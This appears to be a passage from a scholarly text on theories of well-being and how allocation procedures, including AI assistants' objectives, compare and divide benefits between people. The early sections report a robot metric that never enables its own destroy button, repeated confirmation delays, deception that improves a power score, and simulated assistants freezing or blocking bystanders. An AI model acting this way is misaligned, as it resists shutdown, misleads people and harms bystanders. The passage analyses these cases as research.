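However, a machine cannot easily apply the model. Heitzig and Potham object that it requires a deep understanding of what people's activities mean, and that a list of basic capabilities is hard to compile. London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers and do not intend anyone to automate it. They leave open whose interests should come first.

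### Telling Ana about the laboratory

Suppose Ana can reach a career only once she knows about it, and that she would then be certain to get into whichever one she chose. Before the adviser tells her about the laboratory, she can reach one career, so her score is log₂ 1 = 0. Afterwards she can reach three, so her score is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Empowerment and Heitzig and Potham's metric both give these figures if their time horizon is long enough to include the career for which the laboratory would qualify her. If careers count as reachable even when she doesn't know about them, her score is about 1.6 bits both before and after.

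Klyubin's formula has no term for beliefs. If Ana can physically ring the laboratory, the formula counts what would happen if she did, even though she has no idea that she should. Effective empowerment reflects her beliefs only through what she does. That could cause trouble if designers adopted Ellis and colleagues' suggestion that assistants in other fields could take the actions a person would predictably take. Ana predictably stays at the records office, so such an assistant might renew her contract for her.

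Heitzig and Potham's main version does include some beliefs, namely what people expect of each other and what they know about the system's commitments. Suppose a robot can do task A or task B, and Ana has two buttons. If the robot labels them and promises to obey, she can reliably get either task, and her power is 1 bit. If it secretly assigns a task to each button, she has to guess, and her power is −1 bit. That is worse than ignoring her and doing task A, which gives her 0 bits. The metric therefore rewards a system for telling people how it will respond to them.

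But this version assumes that people know the state of the world, including which vacancies exist. Heitzig and Potham drop this assumption in a supplementary version, where people base their beliefs on what they have observed. Telling Ana about the laboratory can then raise her score, because she can act on the news. As written, though, the equations also use her beliefs to estimate where her actions would lead. If her initial beliefs were too optimistic, her score could count a vacancy that does not exist. A designer would have to make sure that the system calculated her chances from the facts.

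The metric can also favour false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham describe two people who each decide whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching her goal. If only one does, she has a 1/3 chance and the other is certain to succeed. If neither does, each has a 1/6 chance. When they correctly predict each other's choices, one cooperates and the other takes advantage of her. With squared probabilities, the formula for combining people's power gives this outcome a penalty of 1 + 9 = 10.

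Now suppose the system convinces each of them that the other will refuse. Both cooperate, because a 1/3 chance is better than a 1/6 chance, and the cost falls to about 3.6. The system would therefore score better if both were wrong. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising gaps between how people expect each other to behave and how they really behave. That would discourage this deception but would not cover false beliefs about vacancies.

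London and Heidari address beliefs more directly. They count information about job openings as a resource, so learning about the laboratory can add a life to Ana's set. Hiding an option from her is one of their examples of deception.

It is less clear that telling Ana would count as real assistance. Suppose she has two goals, satisfying work and restful evenings, and scores life at the records office (4, 8) and life at the laboratory (7, 6). Neither life is better on both goals, so by the formal definition the adviser has not advanced her plans, even though she prefers the laboratory overall. London and Heidari's explanation in words is broader, since it includes adding a new way to pursue her plans without taking any away. The broader reading seems better here, because under the formal definition the adviser's help fails to count only because the new job is more tiring.

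### One person's options at another's expense

Measuring only one person's options encourages a system to ignore everyone else's. A manager's scheduling assistant might reserve all the best meeting rooms in case she needs them, leaving her colleagues with nowhere to meet. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give this example in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* and test how often helping one person reduces another's options in small simulated worlds.

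Each world was a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each tried to reach target squares, and a new target appeared whenever one of them succeeded. An assistant served only the user. In some runs its reward was the user's empowerment, and in others it tried to infer the user's goal and help her reach it. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The table shows how often the bystander's empowerment was lower than this baseline, with 100 layouts in each row.

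| What the assistant could do | Reward: user's empowerment | Reward: user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box or freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The differences between the two objectives could easily be due to chance in the first two rows, but they are clear in the last two. Rewarding empowerment did harm bystanders, but in these worlds inferring the user's goal was no safer and sometimes much more harmful.

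The bystanders lost out in several ways. One assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's target square and stayed there for the rest of the run. In another layout the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box because freeing her did nothing for the user. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so repeatedly when she moved near the user.

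Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant pursuing an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as interference. The assistant that maximised empowerment expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to stop her.

The percentages measure how often bystanders lost influence, not how much they lost. The bystanders also followed fixed rules, whereas real people might complain or find a workaround. Still, the harm came from leaving the bystander out of the objective, not from any incentive to harm anyone.

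One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tested this in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. Rewarding the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer targets. The sum weighted the two people equally, and Yang and colleagues point out that there is no established right answer about whom to prioritise.

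### People who want a decision made

When a person takes one option, she often loses others. If Ana signs a five-year contract with the laboratory, she gives up other work for five years, so a system rewarded according to her future options has an incentive to discourage her from signing.

Heitzig and Potham's system would sometimes delay in this way. In one example, a person asks it to do A or B, and she names the wrong one 10 per cent of the time. If it acts immediately, she gets what she wants with probability 0.9. If it asks her to confirm twice, and starts again whenever her answers conflict, the probability rises to nearly 0.99, even after a small discount for the delay. Asking twice is best here, but the system asks more often the more patient it assumes she is. It asks more often still if its objective also counts her future power, because she keeps the choice until it acts. It does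 eventually obey, because a choice it never carried out would give her no power.

Some of the system's refusals would last longer. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that could enable two buttons, one that pauses it and one that destroys it. In one calculation, the robot's help gives a person about 100 effective options, and at each step there is a 1 per cent chance that she presses either button if she can. The robot never enables the destroy button, because losing its help would permanently reduce her options. But she may want to get rid of the robot even if it is useful.

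Another example is a pill that would put someone into a permanent coma. If she has about 100 options while awake, the system would give her the pill only if the chance of her taking it at each step were less than about one in a million. That is reassuring in the case of a coma, but the system withholds the pill because taking it would close off nearly all her other options, not because it has a special rule about comas.

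Suppose Peter wants to give away his savings and enter a monastery for life, and has thought about it for years. The same arithmetic counts against helping him, and more heavily the more likely he is to go. London and Heidari's second condition has the opposite effect. If the monastery is one of Peter's maximal lives, a system that takes it away must leave him something at least as good by his own values, even if he still has thousands of other careers to choose from.

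## Dividing resources between people

Peter's entry into a monastery takes nothing from anyone else, but a grant given to one person could have been used by others. A procedure for handing out grants therefore requires both an account of what is good for each person and a way to compare one person with another.

### One grant, three claimants

Suppose a charity can pay for one of three projects. Joseph is a poor farmer who is content with his life. A pump would let him water his fields in the dry season and afford a doctor, but it would make him only slightly happier. Victor is rich and miserable. Therapy would help him a great deal, but he will go only if somebody else arranges it and pays. Lucia lives comfortably and has spent ten years writing an opera that she cannot afford to stage. She wants to hear it performed more than anything else, though it would make her only a little happier.

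The table gives each person's level without the grant and with it, on a scale from 0 to 10. Happiness here means affect.

| Standard | Joseph | Victor | Lucia | Gains most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 8 → 8.5 | 2 → 5 | 6 → 7 | Victor |
| Preference satisfaction | 7 → 8 | 6 → 7 | 3 → 7 | Lucia |
| Capabilities | 2 → 6 | 9 → 9.5 | 7 → 8 | Joseph |

A rule that favours the worse off needs an account of who is worse off, and by happiness Joseph is the best off of the three. Many people will nevertheless feel that the grant should go to him because he is the poorest, and will expect such a rule to give it to him.

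We can give priority to the worse off by taking the square root of each score before adding, so that a gain counts for more when it starts from a lower level. If we add up the happiness scores directly, Victor's gain of 3 is six times Joseph's gain of 0.5. With square roots, Victor's gain is √5 − √2, or about 0.82, and Joseph's is √8.5 − √8, or about 0.09, so Victor's claim is more than nine times as strong. Victor's claim would still be stronger than Joseph's if therapy raised Victor's happiness by only 0.3.

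The same thing happens in the other rows, because the person who gains most in each also starts lowest. Priority strengthens Lucia's claim if we count preferences and Joseph's if we count capabilities.

A hedonist can reply that Victor is unusual. Poor people tend to be less happy than rich ones, so a charity that maximised happiness would usually end up helping the poor, and it could exclude millionaires from the start. This is a fair point about whom the charity would help, but the hedonist cannot justify the exclusion by saying that Victor is better off than Joseph, because hedonism implies that Victor is much worse off. And if Joseph is content only because he has learned to expect little, a charity that maximises happiness will keep ranking him last for help.

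### Adding up, giving priority and setting a threshold

In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) points out that researchers on fairness in machine learning often treat what a procedure distributes and the rule for distributing it as a single "fairness metric". Equal predictive accuracy, for example, combines a measure (accuracy) with a rule (equality), and someone who dislikes the result needs to know whether the problem lies in the measure or the rule.

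A social welfare function is the rule written as a formula. Let *wᵢ* be the well-being of person *i* according to whichever theory we have chosen.

| Rule | What it maximises | What we must be able to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Σ *wᵢ* | The size of different people's gains |
| Prioritarian | Σ *g*(*wᵢ*), where *g* rises ever more slowly | Gains and levels |
| Maximin | The lowest *wᵢ* | Levels only |
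| Threshold, by headcount | The number of people with *wᵢ* ≥ *t* | Who is above the line *t* |
| Threshold, by shortfall | −Σ max(0, *t* − *wᵢ*) | How far below the line each person is |

Suppose Victor is a habitual complainer, and his true happiness is always 5 points higher than he reports. The grant would then raise him from 7 to 10. His gain is still 3, so the utilitarian rule still gives him the grant. Maximin does not, because Lucia, at 6, is now the worst off. The utilitarian rule requires less information here, because an error that shifts all of one person's scores equally doesn't change its result.

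A prioritarian who uses square roots also needs a happiness scale with a true zero. Relabelling the scale to run from 100 to 110 changes nobody's happiness, but it reduces Victor's claim from about nine times Joseph's to about six times, which almost removes the priority for the worse off. The power metric for AI assistants that adds up reciprocals is also strongly prioritarian, and it avoids this problem only because having no options is a natural zero.

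The result of a threshold rule depends heavily on whether we count the people below the line or add up their shortfalls. Suppose the line is at 5 and a council can raise people's scores by 4 points in total. It could lift one person from 1 to 5, or eight people from 4.5 to 5. Helping the eight ranks higher by headcount, although the person at 1 needs help most. The two plans tie by shortfall, because each removes 4 points. Neither rule gives the person at 1 extra priority.

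Governments use these headcounts when they set targets for the poverty rate. They often cannot observe what people consume, so they use a proxy means test, which predicts consumption from things like household size and housing, and pay people whose predicted consumption falls below a cut-off. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) studies an alternative, in which a statistical model is trained to set transfers that directly minimise a chosen measure of poverty. Using surveys from 23 countries, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues estimate that cutting the poverty rate there from 12 per cent to 1 per cent would cost $170 billion a year. That is 19 per cent of the cost of a universal basic income, but 5.5 times the resulting reduction in the total shortfall. Much of the money would evidently go to people who are not poor, or give poor people more than they need to reach the poverty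 line.

In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023) turn the choice of measure and rule into questions for the people who build an automated decision system and those affected by it. They ask how to assess what the people affected gain or lose, which groups to compare, what gives people an equal claim, and whether to aim for equality or something else, such as doing the best for the worst-off group. They also ask what the decision maker's own interests are and how far to sacrifice them for fairness.

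Their framework counts only what people gain or lose from the decisions, and ignores how well off they were before. This makes sense for a bank, which may not know much about its applicants' lives. But a bank that equalised the benefits of its loans could treat a rich group and a poor group as equally deserving of the next loan. To give priority to people who are badly off overall, a designer would also have to count how well off they were to begin with.

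### How each theory compares people

For a hedonist, comparing people is simple in principle. If Joseph and Victor feel equally good for equally long, they are equally well off. In practice, we have to compare their survey answers, and they may use the scale differently.

Preferences are harder to compare between people. Victor's choices show how he ranks his own options, and his choices between gambles show how much more he wants some of them than others. But we can't tell from his choices whether he wants therapy more than Lucia wants her opera. One solution is to score each person's worst possible outcome as 0 and their best as 1. This assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, so it gives someone who hardly cares what happens to them the same weight as someone who cares intensely.

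Another solution is cost-benefit analysis, which compares what people would pay. AI Safety Book's *Social Welfare Functions* lists its reliance on money as a limitation, along with its neglect of who gets the benefits. If Victor would pay £2,000 to keep a new road away from his house and Joseph would pay £40, which is most of his savings, the road goes next to Joseph. The UK Treasury's Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending, has allowed analysts to correct for this by giving more weight to people on low incomes. It has suggested calculating the weight by dividing the median income by the person's income and raising the result to the power of 1.3, so a pound to someone on half the median income counts as much as 2^1.3, or about £2.50, to someone on the median.

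We can compare people's capabilities without knowing their mental states, by checking whether Joseph and Victor can each see a doctor, read a contract or leave the district. The weights are again the difficulty. If they differ from person to person, we need a way to compare Joseph's total with Victor's, which is the same problem that preferences raise.

Resources are easier to compare than any of these, which helps explain why they appeal to engineers. Sen criticised Rawls for using a standard that ignores disability, and Lundgard argues that the same criticism applies to machine-learning researchers who treat fairness as dividing resources.

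### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that it is surprisingly hard to avoid adding up utilities. He made three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences between risky prospects obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so a utility function *uᵢ* can represent them.
2. The social ranking of those prospects obeys the same axioms.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, the social ranking is indifferent too.

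It follows that society ranks prospects by a weighted sum, Σ *aᵢuᵢ*. If we also assume that society prefers a prospect whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, all the weights *aᵢ* are positive.

The theorem is a problem for prioritarians. Suppose two people can each have a utility of 4 for certain, or toss a coin that gives them both 9 or both 0. The toss has an expected utility of 4.5 for each, so both prefer it. But a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of their final utilities scores the certain outcome at 2 + 2 = 4 and the toss at ½ × (3 + 3) = 3. She would refuse to let them gamble, although they both want to and would end up equal either way.

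She can say that the gamble risks leaving two people with nothing, and that it is worse for people to be badly off, whatever they were willing to risk. Or she can apply the square root to expected utilities, which makes her favour the toss here but breaks the second assumption. Philosophers and economists who reject that assumption often give another reason, from Peter Diamond. If only one of two people can have a kidney, it seems fairer to toss a coin than to give it to one of them outright. But if a weighted sum assigns the same value whichever person gets the kidney, it must assign that value to the coin toss too.

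Harsanyi's theorem also leaves open how much weight each person's utilities should get. We could multiply Lucia's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, and nothing would change, so giving everyone equal weight is meaningless until we have a common unit for their utilities. Harsanyi thought that we could find one by imagining an equal chance of being each person, with that person's tastes.

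Sen raised a different doubt, about whether *uᵢ* measures well-being. *uᵢ* describes how a person chooses between gambles. If her well-being is the square root of *uᵢ*, a sum of utilities is not a sum of well-being, and the theorem does not support utilitarianism.

Unanimous preferences can also rest on false beliefs. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose instead that two brothers both want to bet the family's savings on a football match. Each is certain that his own team will win, and that the winner will have far more use for the money than his brother. At least one of them is wrong, so their agreement is a poor reason to think the bet is good for them. A procedure that respects unanimous preferences should therefore first check whether those preferences rest on a shared view of the facts.

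The philosopher John Broome reads the theorem as about what is better for each person, not what each person prefers. Hedonists and capability theorists can then use it too, provided their theory ranks every risky prospect. Sen's approach does not, because it leaves some capability sets unranked.

### Monsters, claret and bottomless needs

Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more utility than anyone else from whatever it consumes. Suppose a monster and an ordinary person share 100 units of a resource. The person gets utility √*x* from *x* units, and the monster gets 10√*y* from *y* units. Total utility is highest when the monster has about 99 units.

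Giving priority to the worse off helps less than one might expect. If we maximise the sum of the square roots of the two utilities, the monster still gets about 82 units. Under maximin it gets only 1 unit, because that is enough to make it as well off as the person who gets 99.

A utilitarian can reply that no human being is like this. Parfit thought that we cannot properly imagine a life so much better than ours. If he is right, our reaction to the example may be weak evidence against utilitarianism. But an allocation procedure relies on measures of well-being, which can make an ordinary person look like a utility monster. If it adds up the gains that people report, someone who exaggerates gets more than someone who is modest. A scale that stops at 10 limits the effect of exaggeration, and so does scoring everyone's preferences from 0 to 1.

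The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin raised the opposite problem in 1981. He imagined Louis, who deliberately cultivates refined tastes and then needs plovers' eggs and old claret to be as satisfied as other people are with ordinary food. A rule that equalises satisfaction has to give Louis more money than everyone else.

Suppose Louis, like the disabled man in the earlier example, gets half as much utility as another person from any given share. Maximin then gives Louis 80 of the 100 units and the utilitarian rule gives him 20, just as they do for the disabled man. A procedure must consider more than utility to distinguish the two men. Counting capabilities would distinguish them, because any plausible list of capabilities includes being able to move around but not drinking claret.

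Dworkin himself argues that people should have fair shares of resources and pay for their tastes out of those shares. The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that many people never chose their expensive tastes and should not be left worse off by bad luck. Lucia may be one of them, since she did not choose to care about opera. But Dworkin could point out that she would not want a pill that removed her ambition, so she can hardly call it a handicap.

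This objection is stronger against using preference satisfaction as a target for allocation than against it as a theory of well-being. A desire theorist can accept that the charity owes Lucia nothing extra and still believe that staging the opera would do her more good than therapy would do Victor. But anyone designing an allocation procedure has to consider how people will respond to it. If grants go to those with the strongest unmet ambitions, applicants have a reason to develop such ambitions or pretend to have them.

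Measuring well-being by capabilities also leads to a difficult case. Suppose Rosa has an illness that leaves her at 1 on the capability scale, and £10,000 of care would raise her by only 0.01. Under a rule that always helps the worst off, she would receive one grant after another. After a hundred grants she would be at 2, and the same money could have raised a hundred farmers like Joseph from 2 to 6.

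A prioritarian avoids this. With square roots, a grant to Joseph is worth about 1.04 and a grant to Rosa about 0.005, so Joseph comes first because his grant is worth about 200 times as much. That may seem too harsh on Rosa, who did nothing to deserve her illness. One response is to guarantee her basic care regardless of the formula. Capability theorists can add that resources sometimes do more good when they change people's surroundings. A ramp at the clinic costs the same whether one wheelchair user needs it or fifty, and it can raise all of their scores. This won't help Rosa if changing her surroundings makes little difference to her. Sen argues that disabled people have a claim to extra help, but he doesn't establish how large that claim is.

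### What health services and treasuries count

Officials already use units that correspond roughly to the three theories. The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, scores a year in full health as 1 and a year in a state no better than death as 0. Researchers describe health states by features such as mobility, pain and anxiety, then ask members of the public to make hypothetical choices between them. If someone thinks ten years in a certain state are as good as eight years in full health, that state scores 0.8 for her. The scores are therefore based on preferences, but mostly those of people who are imagining the illness.

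The well-being-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. It measures how people rate their lives, whatever the cause, so it can cover loneliness or noise as well as illness.

The health economist Joanna Coast and her colleagues developed the ICECAP questionnaires to measure capabilities, meaning what people are able to have or do. The adult version covers stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment, each at four levels. The weights come from the public's choices, and scores run from 0 for no capability to 1 for full capability. The answers still depend on people knowing their options, and Ana did not know hers.

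The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on well-being values a WELLBY at £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000, in 2019 prices. The Treasury has valued a QALY at about £70,000. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service in England on treatments, long treated a much lower figure, £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, as the normal limit for a new treatment. In December 2025 the government announced that this limit would rise to between £25,000 and £35,000. The Treasury's figure reflects what people would pay for better health, while NICE's limit has more to do with a fixed budget, in which money spent on one treatment is not available for others.

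To see how the choice of unit can reverse a decision, take two invented treatments that cost the same and whose benefits last one year:

| Treatment | Life satisfaction | Value at £13,000 per WELLBY | Health score | Value at £70,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee surgery | +0.3 | £3,900 | +0.2 | £14,000 |
| Therapy for depression | +1.0 | £13,000 | +0.1 | £7,000 |

A department that counts WELLBYs would pay for therapy, and one that counts QALYs would pay for surgery.

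The direction of this difference is realistic. In a 2012 study, Paul Dolan and Robert Metcalfe compared people's hypothetical choices about health problems with the reported well-being of people who had those problems. Anxiety and depression were associated with a far greater loss of well-being than difficulty in walking, but people making hypothetical choices weighted the two much more similarly. The study compared health problems, not treatments, so it does not show which treatment does more good per pound.

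A hedonist will trust the reported well-being, because people who imagine an illness may forget that it is easier to get used to being unable to climb stairs than to anxiety. A capability theorist can answer that people who have adapted still cannot climb stairs. They can agree on all the data and still disagree about what the health service should buy.

All three units are used to add up gains, which by itself gives no priority to the worse off. Since 2022, NICE has been able to give some priority by multiplying the QALYs from treatments for severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, depending on how much healthy life patients would otherwise lose. It measures severity by health alone, so a poor patient has no stronger claim than a rich one with the same disease. Users of ICECAP have also tried counting only gains that bring people up to a sufficient level of capability.

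### What did PROGRESA value?

Officials do not always say what they are trying to increase, or for whom. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) infers the values that would justify the choices made in PROGRESA, a Mexican aid programme. The programme began in 1997 and gave poor households about 197 pesos a month (then about $20) on condition that they attended clinics and schools. It ranked households by a poverty score.

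We can't infer an agency's values from its ranking of households alone. Suppose a grant would give one household a benefit of 3 and another a benefit of 1. If the agency chooses the second household, it is either giving that household's welfare more than three times as much weight or making a mistake. If it chooses the first, it might weight their welfare equally. So the researchers had to estimate how much each household would gain.

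They could do this because the government had introduced the programme at different times in different places. Of 506 villages, it randomly chose 320 to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. Björkegren and colleagues used this difference to predict the programme's effect on each household's consumption, on its young children's sick days and on the school days its older children missed. Then they looked for the weights that best explained the ranking of 7,767 households. In their model, the value of helping household *i* is

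*w*(*xᵢ*) × (Σ *bⱼ*Δ*vᵢⱼ* + *a*).

Here Δ*vᵢⱼ* is the programme's effect on outcome *j*, and *bⱼ* is the importance of that outcome. The constant *a* is the value of giving the money regardless of those effects, and *w*(*xᵢ*) is the weight on households with characteristics *xᵢ*, such as income and size.

PROGRESA ranked indigenous households much higher than others, by about 61 log points on the paper's scale. Indigenous households also gained much more, especially in consumption. Once the model allowed for these larger gains, the implied weight on their welfare was about a sixth lower than on that of other households, so the higher ranking does not imply favouritism. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), an earlier version of the paper that used a smaller sample and estimated the gains differently, reported a difference of 11.7 per cent.

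The result depends on how the researchers count consumption. Their main analysis uses its logarithm, so a 10 per cent rise counts equally for rich and poor. When they counted every peso equally instead, the weight on indigenous households became positive, but it was still much smaller relative to the other weights than one would expect from the ranking. It is safe to conclude that larger gains explain much of the priority for indigenous households. But we cannot tell whether the programme valued their welfare slightly more or slightly less than other people's without deciding what welfare is.

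The model can also be used to test whether a policy defers to people's preferences. If officials agree with a family about how it should spend money, they have no reason to care what it buys, because the benefit lies in having more to spend. All of the value should then be in *a*. Björkegren and colleagues strongly rejected this prediction. About 55 per cent of the implied benefit came from providing the money and about 45 per cent from higher consumption, which the policy seemed to give more weight to than households did. Less than 1 per cent came from health and schooling, although policy documents had stressed both. However, the estimates for health and schooling are imprecise, and the programme had almost no average effect on missed school days.

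Planners with other values would have allocated the money differently. One who cared only about consumption would have given indigenous households far more priority, while one who cared only about schooling would have favoured richer households over poorer ones. Both might describe themselves as expanding what poor families can do, so a ministry that adopts capabilities as its target would still have to make most of the choice between these priorities.

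Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023 and found that respondents would give indigenous households slightly more weight than others and value children's health more than the programme did. The government's 2003 revision of the poverty score implied a slightly positive weight on indigenous households, but less extra weight on the poor.

The researchers call their method a "value audit". In VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), they suggest that a charity could audit a planned vaccine programme without the government's permission. The charity would need good evidence of who benefits, which usually means a trial. The audit also assumes that policymakers place no value on the outcomes it leaves out. It can go wrong in the same way as inferring Joan's values from her smoking, because officials who were wrong about who would benefit may not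 have held the values their choices imply. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this and say officials who dislike the implied values can change the policy.

### The poorest or those who gain most?

In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) took a planner's values as given and asked whom the planner should choose to receive resources. They used a trial in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000, three-quarters of an average household's annual spending, to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages.

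The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households, which interviewers visited again between 9 and 31 months after payments were due to start. A machine-learning method called a generalised random forest used 16 facts recorded beforehand, such as household size and major possessions, to predict how much each household would consume without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. To avoid results that looked better than they should, the researchers sorted each household using a model that had not been trained on that household's data. They then compared the half predicted to be most deprived with the half predicted to gain most.

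The most deprived half and the half that gained most from the money overlapped but differed a good deal. Consumption per person was 45 per cent lower in the most deprived half, but the money raised household consumption by 64 per cent more in the half that gained most. Household size was the best predictor of both deprivation and gains. Larger households were less deprived without the money and also gained more from it, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business.

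Under logarithmic utility, an extra shilling is worth twice as much to someone who consumes half as much. On that assumption, a rough calculation is that each shilling counts for about 1.8 times as much in the most deprived half as in the other half. But the effect is about 1.6 times as large in the other half, so the two differences nearly cancel.

A planner does not have to take either half as a whole, however. Haushofer and colleagues let one choose household by household, using the welfare function

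*W*(*y*) = (1 − *e*^(−*αy*))/*α*,

where *y* is consumption per person and a higher *α* gives more priority to the poor. At *α* = 0 the planner just adds up consumption. For values of *α* from 0 to 0.015, a range that includes the equivalent of logarithmic utility, the planner chose at least as many of the households that gained most as of the most deprived. The version of *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* published in 2025 concludes that it is unattractive to target deprivation alone unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive.

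The range for *α* comes partly from research on how much risk people will accept with their own money. Someone who thinks justice requires giving the poor more weight than these risk preferences imply could reasonably choose a higher value. Everyone in the analysis was poor enough to have a thatched roof, so the results do not support giving money to the rich on the grounds that they would invest it well.

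The statistical method mattered too. Ordinary regression picked out households whose gains it greatly overestimated. Björkegren and colleagues used ordinary regression for their main estimates but report similar results with a random-forest method.

Food security seemed to be an exception. On an index covering things like skipped meals, the more deprived households gained more. Haushofer and colleagues think this is largely because the index reflects food per person, and the same sum of money does less for each member of a large family. The trade-off returned when they looked at the household's total food consumption. But food per person may be the better measure for someone who cares about whether each person is adequately nourished.

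They also note, citing Sen, that the results might differ if they measured capabilities. Suppose a widow who cannot walk far receives the $1,000 and pays a neighbour's son to take her to church and the clinic. She doesn't start a business, and her income returns to its earlier level once the money is gone. A model trained on income would put her among those who gain least, even though she can go where she likes while the money lasts.

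## Combined targets, constraints and uncertainty between theories

A designer may want to count both the widow's trips to church and her enjoyment of them as good for her, and can do so by combining theories of well-being. Other designers keep a single target but limit how a system may pursue it, or give up maximising.

### Happiness that would survive the facts

In his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*, Wayne Sumner identifies well-being with authentic happiness, which is satisfaction that is both informed and autonomous. A person's satisfaction is informed if it would survive learning the facts. It is autonomous if she judges her life by her own standards, rather than by standards she acquired through manipulation or upbringing and has never been able to question.

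In the records office, Ana rates her life 8. Suppose she would rate it only 5 if she knew about the laboratory. Her satisfaction is then uninformed. If we use the rating she would give, ten years of ignorance are worth 50 and telling her is worth 70. But if she would still rate her old life 7.5, ignorance is worth 75 and not telling her is better. Authentic happiness therefore favours telling Ana only if the news would lower her rating of her old life below 7. It would if her ratings follow her preferences, but people can prefer a life that they find less satisfying.

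An alternative to using the corrected rating is to give uninformed happiness no weight, which seems too harsh. A man who slightly overestimates his pension, and would lower his rating from 8 to 7.9 if he knew the truth, is not badly off.

The autonomy condition is harder to apply. If Jayamma's standards are not her own, we know we can't take her answer at face value, but we don't know what answer to put in its place. A system would have to predict how she would judge her life if she had grown up in better conditions, and its designers would have to say which conditions are better. The main drawback of Sumner's theory as a target is that we would have to guess this rating instead of collecting it.

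### Opportunities to be happy

Binder (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being Capabilities*, wants governments to improve people's opportunities to become happy rather than raise happiness directly. A person's "subjective well-being capabilities" are the levels of happiness she could reach, given her resources and conversion factors. Binder describes this view as still mainly a form of hedonism, although by happiness he means a person's overall judgement of her life.

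This lets Binder say which functionings belong on the list and how to weight them, which Sen left open. He includes whatever research finds makes people happier, such as health, work and friends, and weights each item by the strength of its effect. He expects the core of the list to be similar everywhere because human biology is similar everywhere, and he also allows for what each person has learned to like.

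The list also gives Binder a way to look for adaptation. Suppose Meera and a neighbour both rate their lives 7, but Meera has worse health and less money. Binder would treat the difference in their circumstances as a sign of how far Meera has adapted. He applies the same reasoning to Afghans, who have reported high well-being despite poverty, poor health and constant war, though he accepts that culture might explain some of the discrepancy.

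Binder's method has the same difficulty as Schokkaert's proposal to take weights from happiness data. If nearly everyone who lives in a damp flat has stopped minding the damp, it will drop off the list. The method is therefore better at detecting unusual adaptation than adaptation that a whole population shares.

It also leaves Ana's case unclear. While she is ignorant of the facts, she can reach only one level of happiness, 8. Once she knows them, she can stay where she is and rate her life 5, or move and rate it 7. She then has more options, but even the best leaves her less happy than before. Binder wants people to have the most favourable set possible, but his definition does not determine which of these two sets is more favourable. He also values having different routes to the same happiness, yet his formula includes only the levels, so two careers that would each give Ana a 7 count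 once.

Binder acknowledges that opportunities for happiness are hard to measure, and he expects researchers to use reported happiness and the functionings associated with it instead. These substitutes may be good enough to guide a government's general policy, which is his purpose, but a system that maximised them would again be maximising happiness scores.

### Comparing lives by each person's own ranking

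The economist Marc Fleurbaey combines functionings with preferences. His equivalence approach fixes a reference level for every functioning except one, usually income. A person's equivalent income is the income that, together with those reference levels, would be exactly as good as her actual life according to her own informed ranking. We can then compare equivalent incomes between people.

Suppose we measure health from 0 to 1, and Iris and Karl both have a chronic illness that puts them at 0.5. Iris earns £30,000 and ranks possible lives by income × health. Karl earns £24,000 and cares less about health, so he ranks lives by income × √health.

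| Measure | Iris | Karl | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | £30,000 | £24,000 | Karl |
| Equivalent income, full health as reference | £15,000 | about £17,000 | Iris |
| Equivalent income, health of 0.5 as reference | £30,000 | £24,000 | Karl |

With full health as the reference, Iris is worse off than Karl even though she earns more, because her illness deprives her of something she cares about a great deal. How cheerful they feel makes no difference. Louis needs old claret to be satisfied, but he would not have a stronger claim than anyone else merely because he is hard to please.

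The table also shows the main drawback: changing the reference reverses the result. Fleurbaey argues for using full health as the reference, because it seems reasonable to compare two perfectly healthy people by income alone, without asking how much each would mind being ill. It is less obvious what the reference should be for friendship, or for how interesting someone's work is.

The choice of reference matters much less when we compare two possible lives for the same person, because the life she ranks higher always has the higher equivalent income. Once informed, Ana prefers the laboratory, so the approach favours telling her. Suppose both posts pay £30,000, and she would think the laboratory at £26,000 as good as the records office at £30,000. With laboratory work as the reference, her equivalent income is £26,000 if nobody tells her and £30,000 if the adviser does.

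The approach can also count a loss after a person's mood has adapted to it. A man who has lost the use of his legs may regain his good spirits and still rank a life in which he can walk above the one he has. The approach doesn't help if his ranking has adapted too, or if he cannot say how much income would make up for the loss.

### Forbidding deception

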